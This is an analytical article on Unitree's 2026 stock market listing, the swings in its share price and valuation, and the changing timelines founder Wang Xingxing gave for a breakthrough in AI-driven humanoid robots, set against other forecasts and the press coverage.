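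The share price recovered just as abruptly, doubling from its October low in 18 trading days, according to 东方财富网's *404.03元→809元！宇树科技18个交易日股价翻倍 市值重回3000亿元* (2026), although Unitree's profit had fallen in the third quarter. On 23 October, the shares rose by the exchange's 20% daily limit to 624 yuan, as 金融界's *宇树科技20CM涨停，市值重返2500亿* (2026) reported.

Some news about robots in this period was encouraging, including Wang's shorter forecast. Apple researchers also tested a control system on Unitree's G1 in six places they had not mapped beforehand. The robot averaged a 91% success rate over 360 single-task trials, according to 胡's *宇树科技盘中市值重回3000亿元* (2026). The result is promising for Apple's software but adds little directly to Unitree's profit.

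The price hit the daily limit again on 23 November, when several other robot-related shares did the same. 凤凰网's *宇树科技20%涨停，股价升至708元* (2026) links the rise partly to Elon Musk's forecast that Tesla's Optimus humanoid should be able to wash dishes and take out the rubbish within 12 to 18 months. It would be odd for a rival's forecast to raise Unitree's value by a fifth in a day unless investors were buying anything connected with humanoids.

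On 30 November China announced export controls on certain legged robots, including machines that can run at 20 km an hour or travel 15 km on one charge. Exporters will need a licence for them from 29 December. On 1 December Unitree's shares fell 8.04% to about 746 yuan, leaving the company worth about 302 billion yuan (about $45 billion at August's exchange rate).

The controls apply mainly to powerful four-legged robots and exempt most humanoids. Morgan Stanley estimates that industrial robot dogs, the products most likely to need licences, will bring in about 10% of Unitree's revenue in 2026. The one-day fall cut the company's value by about 26 billion yuan, more than 15 times its 2025 revenue.

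### A bubble or a reasonable bet?

Dong Baozhen, who chairs the Beijing asset manager Lingtong Shengtai, calls the rise a bubble. He told Reuters that the offer price and the first-day price were so far apart that "either one of them must be wrong", and he thought it was the first-day price. In his view, investors had got carried away by the story of a technological revolution. An investor quoted by Yicai Global also saw a bubble across embodied AI, because companies had not yet found a lasting business model.

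The gap between the offer price and the first-day price is weaker evidence than Dong suggests. China's listing system tends to produce low offer prices, so the gap would be large even if the first-day price were sensible. Profits are better evidence for his case. HSBC's analysts added another reason for doubt in July, writing that the boom in humanoid shipments was unlikely to last another year or two without much better AI models.

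Investors may have been betting rationally on Unitree's share of a future market that barely exists today, in which case its present profits hardly matter. One reason to make that bet is that Unitree already makes money, has sold thousands of humanoids and designs its own motors. Xinhua cites a forecast by the research firm IDC that makers will ship more than 510,000 humanoids worldwide in 2030.

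If the forecast is right and Unitree keeps the 31% market share it had in the first half of 2026, it would sell about 158,000 humanoids in the forecast year. At the 2025 average price of about 160,000 yuan, those sales would bring in 25 billion yuan. If Unitree also matched its 2025 profit margin of 35% before one-off items, it would earn 8.8 billion yuan.

A value of 342 billion yuan is 39 times that profit, almost exactly the industry's current average ratio. So even if everything went this well, someone who bought at 845 yuan could make nothing by 2030, unless investors still valued Unitree at a higher multiple of profit than the industry average. The calculation leaves out robot dogs, which would add profit. But prices are likely to fall as rivals expand. If Unitree's average price halved and its profit margin fell to 20%, the same value would be 135 times profit.

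A buyer might reply that 510,000 robots is far too few. If a humanoid could pass Wang's 80% test at a price families could afford, makers might sell tens of millions. A small chance of that could justify a high price today. A 10% chance that Unitree will be worth 3.4 trillion yuan (about $500 billion) would justify a valuation of roughly 340 billion yuan, ignoring the years of waiting and assuming the shares are worthless otherwise.

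This argument is coherent, but it requires both a breakthrough in AI and that Unitree, not just AgiBot, Tesla or whoever supplies the AI model, profits from it. The United States, one of Unitree's larger foreign markets, banned new models of foreign-made robots in July.

I find the first-day price hard to defend, though not impossible. Even Nomura, which liked the company, valued it at less than half that price. The later swings don't show whether the first-day price was justified, because share prices can stay too high or too low for months. But the price halved and then doubled within 15 weeks while the business changed far less, so it is a poor measure of how close robots are to being useful.

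### Who gained from the jump?

The clearest winners were investors who received shares in the offering. Small investors enter a lottery for these shares. A winning lot of 500 shares cost 75,400 yuan and was worth almost 475,000 yuan more at the opening, a record for the first day of a listing under China's current registration system, according to Ma. By the close, the gain was 347,100 yuan. Institutions gained the same amount per share, but some had to wait before they could sell all of theirs.

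Wang and the earlier investors, who include Alibaba, Tencent and several state-backed funds, became much richer on paper. Wang controlled 34.76% of Unitree before the offering, according to the draft prospectus. That stake was worth about 19 billion yuan at the offer price and 107 billion at the first day's close. But he can't sell for the first three years, and most of the other early holders must wait until at least August 2027. If many of them sell then, the price will be harder to sustain because far more shares will be available than on the first day.

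Unitree received 6.1 billion yuan, and would have received the same if the shares had fallen. At the close, the new shares were worth 28 billion yuan more than investors had paid for them. The company could not have raised all of that, because selling 40 million shares at 845 yuan would have required many more buyers at that price. But if it had sold them at Nomura's 370 yuan, it would have raised nearly 9 billion yuan more, about 60 times its 2025 research spending. The high share price may still help if Unitree sells more shares later or uses them to pay staff.

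People who bought on the first day did worst. They paid an average of about 900 yuan a share, and were down 55% at the October low and still down 17% on 1 December. Regulators favour a low offer price to protect small investors, but it protected only those who won shares in the lottery.

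## Why did the caution come the day after, and how has Wang's forecast changed?

Investors who paid about 900 yuan a share on 19 August could read the next day that the breakthrough might be ten years away. Wang had given the same range on state television in July, before institutions bid for the shares, so he had not kept his doubts to himself until Unitree sold them. The bigger change in his forecast came in October, when he became much more optimistic.

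### Ten forecasts in fifteen months

Wang has not always predicted the same thing, so the table gives the event as well as the wait.

| Date | Occasion | What he predicted | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | World Robot Conference, Beijing | The breakthrough moment for robotics | Within five years at the latest |
| February 2026 | Press report | Large-scale commercial use | Three to five years, ten at most |
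| 22 July 2026 | Internet forum, Xi'an | Robots work in most unfamiliar settings | Two to three years at the fastest |
| July 2026 | State television interview | The "ChatGPT moment" | Two to ten years |
| 20 August 2026 | World Robot Conference, Beijing | Robots do about 80% of tasks in unfamiliar places | Two to three years at the fastest, five to ten at the slowest |
| 24 September 2026 | Trade expo, Hangzhou | Robots pass the 80% test | The next few years |
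| 12 October 2026 | Industry fair, Shanghai | The tipping point for embodied AI | One to two years at the fastest |
| 22 October 2026 | Unitree's partner conference, Hangzhou | Further progress in AI for robots | One to two years if fast, two to three if slow |
| 4 November 2026 | World Internet Conference, Wuzhen | A tipping point for the robot industry or its models | Very likely 2027 |
| 26 November 2026 | Business conference, Beijing | Breakthroughs in AI models for robots | The next few years, perhaps one or two |

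Quiroz-Gutierrez noted that the August 2026 range was more cautious than Wang's forecast from the year before. The latest date he gave for the breakthrough had moved from 2030 to 2036. But Wang had already pushed back his forecast before the listing. *王兴兴：5到10年机器人走进家庭 从“能动”到“能想”的挑战*, published on 27 July, reports the range of two to ten years from his television interview.

In February, Wang expected large-scale commercial use in three to five years, and in ten at most, TechNode reported. He thinks such use will begin only after robots pass his 80% test, so he must have expected that breakthrough sooner. By August he allowed ten years for the breakthrough alone, which is a more pessimistic forecast. He also compared February's robots to a ten-year-old child. That seems generous, because a ten-year-old can fetch a medicine box from any table.

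How cautious Wang sounds often depends on whether he mentions his slow forecast as well as his fast one. Phoenix's account of his Xi'an speech includes only the fast forecast, although he gave state television both in the same month. Phoenix reported that in September he said only that the tipping point should come in the next few years, which is consistent with nearly everything else in the table.

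Wang's forecast did change in October. On the 12th he again gave only a fast case, now one to two years. 胡 (2026), in *七个交易日累计涨幅超65%，宇树科技提示风险*, reported that ten days later he added a slow case of two to three years. Compared with August, his earliest date was ten months earlier, moving from August 2028 to October 2027, and his latest was almost seven years earlier, moving from August 2036 to October 2029. The slow case therefore changed more, although the headlines were about the fast one. The prediction had also become vaguer, because in 胡's account Wang spoke of further progress and didn't mention the 80% test.

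In Wuzhen on 4 November, Wang's forecast was 2027. Yicai reports that in the same talk he gave one to three years for solving the problem of the last few millimetres, which he called the key remaining obstacle. If robots must overcome it first, 2027 is possible only if the solution comes near the early end of that range. Three weeks later he was less definite and spoke of breakthroughs "in the next few years, or even just one or two years", according to Yicai Global's *Profitability Isn’t Absolute Criterion for Judging Robotic Firms, Unitree Founder Says* (2026).

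On that occasion he also made a separate forecast, that China would make more robots than cars within five to ten years. This depends on what counts as a robot. Yicai Global cites official 2025 figures of 19.35 million robots "in a broad sense" and 34.78 million cars. If Wang meant humanoids, output would have to grow by about 80% a year for ten years from the roughly 100,000 expected in 2026. Gasgoo reports that he spoke of more than 20 million robots a year, which would not exceed current car output.

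### Why did he say it on 20 August?

Nobody has documented Wang's motive, but the dates make some explanations more likely than others.

The simplest explanation is that Wang was already due to speak. The exhibition was open on 19 August, and that day Yicai had a livestream page ready for his talk on the next decade of the humanoid industry. The page is timestamped 16:09, about an hour after the Shanghai market closes, so it doesn't prove that he had planned the talk before he knew the first day's share price. But a large conference is unlikely to choose its first speaker the afternoon before. Wang had also spoken there the previous year, and his videos must have taken more than an evening to make.

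Wang had made most of his argument even earlier. He proposed the 80% test in March at Nvidia's conference. Sina reported that he also discussed there how robots could generalize across tasks, learn from less data and gain more from larger-scale reinforcement learning. In July he gave state television the two-to-ten-year range and said weak generalization was the problem. The article about that interview appeared on 27 July, and Unitree began asking institutions for bids soon afterwards, Global Times reported. Any fund could therefore have known about his doubts before bidding, which is the best evidence that he did not hide them until investors had paid.

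The chairman of a newly listed company also has reasons to lower expectations. Shareholders who bought at a very high price may blame him if it collapses. Wang can't sell his own shares for three years, so one day of very high prices is of little direct use to him. These reasons may have affected his tone, but they applied just as much in October, when he was saying the breakthrough might be a year away.

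The timing of Wang's forecasts only partly supports the cynical view that he talks the shares down when they are expensive and up when they are cheap. August and early October fit, but November doesn't, because he named 2027 on a day when Unitree had the fourth-highest share price on the mainland exchanges.

Unitree had already disclosed many of the risks in its prospectus. The prospectus warned that consumers had little real need for humanoids yet, and reported that revenue growth had slowed to 68% in the first quarter of 2026 and that profit before one-off items had fallen by 53% (张, 2026, *7个交易日股价涨超65%！宇树科技市值重回2700亿元*). Someone who had read it would have learned little about the business from the speech. This makes it less likely that Wang had held back bad news until the speech, though it doesn't explain why he chose to repeat the risks.

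The company's formal warnings have been steadier than its founder's forecasts. On 26 October, after its shares had risen by about 65% in seven trading days, Unitree told investors that the humanoid industry was still at an early stage of commercialization. According to 张, Unitree listed unsolved problems with perception, stable movement and data, and warned that the share price might fall back. The exchange's rules on abnormal trading prompted the notice, so it is weak evidence of Wang's own view. But it came four days after he had told Unitree's partners that even the slow case was two to three years.

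The most likely explanation is that Wang gave a talk that was already on the programme and repeated a forecast he had made in July, and that it became news because of the share price.

### How the press told it

Fortune's headline on Quiroz-Gutierrez's article said that robots were "still years from" their ChatGPT moment despite the 460% rise. Two Chinese trade papers, China Science Daily (Gao) and China Electronics News (Wu and colleagues), ran headlines saying that the moment could come in two to three years at the fastest. All three articles gave the full range further down.

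In its report on the fall in the shares, Global Times said the industry could reach the tipping point in two to three years. It left out Wang's qualifier "at the fastest" and his slower estimate.

The coverage doesn't divide neatly between China and the West. The summary above Reuters' report in The Jerusalem Post, *Unitree CEO predicts AI breakthrough for humanoid robots*, mentioned only two to three years, while the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily put the whole range in its headline that day. Reuters also wrote that the leap would come within five to ten years "at the latest", which sounds like a promise, but Wang had offered those years as the slow case in a sentence that began with "I hope".

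Electronic Products World observed in October that most discussion of the speech had focused on the "ChatGPT moment". Wang's predicted date for it was easier to fit into a headline than the topics he spent much longer on: his robots, why they fail and the self-evolution loop.

A headline also overstated Wang's October revision. TechRadar's *Unitree CEO says robotics breakthrough could happen in 2027* added in its headline that GPT-7, OpenAI's next major model, would power the breakthrough. In the article, Wang mentions GPT-7 only as an example, saying it is "possible that, say, a GPT-7 model" could solve the problem. He did name 2027 himself three weeks later.

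### Did the speech push the shares down?

Unitree's shares fell 18.7% on the day of the speech, and Caixin paired the fall with Wang's remarks in its headline. More than a third of the drop came when trading opened. Wang gave his forecast in the second half of a morning talk, so the opening fall probably came first. The shares were down 11% when Reuters published its report, and they fell further in the afternoon.

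The analysts quoted by Global Times called the fall a normal adjustment after an "extremely hot" offering, and none blamed the speech. Some shareholders may have sold because of the speech, especially if they had missed the July interview. But many would have wanted to take profits after such a rise whatever Wang said, and no available figures separate the two groups.

October's share prices give rough, mixed evidence on whether Wang's forecasts move the shares strongly. He was optimistic on 12 October, but the shares fell to their low three days later. They rose by the daily limit on 23 October, the day after the partner conference, and 金融界's *宇树科技升至A股第五高价股 7天累涨超60%* (2026) connects the rally with what he said there.

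However, the rally had begun about a week before that conference. Unitree had also just released a video of a new robot lifting a car with its bare hands. And JPMorgan had recently raised its rating of the stock by two steps, from "underweight" to "overweight", with a price target of 995 yuan for December 2027, according to 财新网's *宇树科技七日狂飙65%触发异动 公司提示风险* (2026). Wang's words may have helped the stock in October and hurt it in August, but they don't look like the main cause in either month.

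### Other people's dates

Forecasts for humanoids differ partly because people are predicting different events.

| Who | Date of forecast | What would happen | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, Tesla | November 2026 | Tesla's Optimus washes dishes and takes out the rubbish | 12 to 18 months |
| Wang He, Galbot | August 2026 | Robots succeed at 70% to 80% of everyday tasks without special training | 2028 |
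| Pan Helin, adviser to China's industry ministry | August 2026 | A true boom in humanoids | Possibly 2027, possibly a decade away |
| Rodney Brooks, roboticist | September 2025 | The first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity | More than ten years |

Wang's August range covered almost all of these. His fast case was close to Wang He's forecast of 2028, and his slow case was just after the earliest date Brooks thought possible. His October range includes none of the dates Brooks thought possible.

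Musk's milestone is the easiest to reach, because one robot washing dishes in one kitchen would meet it. Wang He's milestone is much closer to Wang Xingxing's, although Wang He also wants ordinary owners to be able to train the robot further.

Pan was asking a commercial question. He told Global Times that humanoids are expensive and struggle to outperform industrial robots in factories, robot vacuum cleaners in homes, or specialized companion robots. A robot could pass Wang's test in 2028 and still lose to those machines on price, so Pan's boom might come years after Wang's breakthrough. Pan's range is too wide to help anyone planning a factory much, but he is frank about how little he thinks anybody knows.

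The three founders who sell humanoids give the earliest dates. They have the most to gain from optimism, while Brooks stands to gain from pessimism. But the founders also see unpublished results from their own laboratories, so their agreement is hard to interpret.

Some companies are making plans without waiting for the breakthrough. At the Shanghai fair where Wang shortened his forecast, Xiang Shaoqing, a co-founder of the robotics company Sharpa, announced that the company would put 30,000 robots into restaurants, shops and hotels, 金融界 reported. For comparison, China delivered more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to an industry body cited by The Jerusalem Post, although research firms counted only about half as many. Wang said at the fair that commercial services might adopt robots sooner than factories. This is plausible for simple jobs, because a hotel can tolerate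 a slow delivery better than an assembly line can. But hotels and restaurants are also less predictable than factories.

### Were there good reasons for the October revision?

Wang changed his mind mainly because of GPT-6. China Daily quotes him as saying that the model had greatly improved understanding across the industry and that Unitree's tests of it on robots had gone very well. These results were new, so it was reasonable for him to revise his view. Outside tests partly support him. GPT-6 Astra could pick up rigid objects with robots it had never trained on, but it never managed to insert a plug.

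His second reason was that GPT-7, due in 2027, might solve the remaining problems outright. He was extrapolating, because he had no results from GPT-7. General-purpose models have improved at controlling robots very quickly, and another large gain would not be surprising. But a model that is better at recognizing a socket and planning how to reach it may still be unable to detect by touch whether the plug has caught on the socket's edge.

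Wang seems to know this. In Wuzhen he said that leading models were already good at spatial reasoning and could plan tasks, but that robots still had fairly low success rates at delicate jobs such as taking a phone apart or threading a needle. He blamed their poor understanding of contact and touch. At the end of November he said again that language models had not solved the problems of physical interaction, the same obstacle he had described in August, when he allowed up to ten years.

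He also said in Wuzhen that the world's best models were very close to passing his 80% test. That is hard to reconcile with the results from RoboColosseum, where no model scored above 13% in any category of the open track in September and October. Those results were for robot arms, and Wang may have been thinking of newer systems, but he gave no success rate for an unfamiliar home. Yicai cautioned that a high success rate at a fixed workstation does not show that a robot can work elsewhere.

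Wang's view of data had also changed. In July he told state television that data from the physical world was scarce and very expensive to collect. In November he said that Unitree could cheaply and fairly easily deploy a thousand or even ten thousand robots to gather it, and that the real problem was that its models left much of the data unused. If he is right, progress could be faster than it looked in the summer, since a better model could learn from existing recordings. He gave no figures for how much data goes unused or how much Unitree's models would improve by using it.

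Wang explained the revision partly as a correction of his own habits. In Shanghai he called his past lack of faith in AI his worst error, China Daily reported. Repeatedly guessing too late would be a good reason to guess earlier, but his record on this question doesn't show that bias, because he postponed his latest date between 2025 and the summer of 2026.

Wang also had business reasons for optimism. The October conference was for companies that Unitree wants as partners, and they are more likely to invest if they expect a breakthrough soon. Unitree's profits were falling as it spent more on AI, and that spending is easier to defend if it will pay off within a year or two. None of this shows that he was insincere, and he gave similar forecasts to audiences with no connection to Unitree.

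The new evidence supports an earlier fast case better than it supports cutting the slow case from ten years to three. GPT-6 gave Wang reason to think that robots would soon understand unfamiliar rooms. To rule out a wait of more than three years, he would also need reason to think that they would soon handle what they find there, and he says they still do that badly.

Wang's November forecast is at least easy to check. It will have failed if no robot has come near the 80% test by the end of 2027, whereas nobody could have proved the August range wrong before August 2036.
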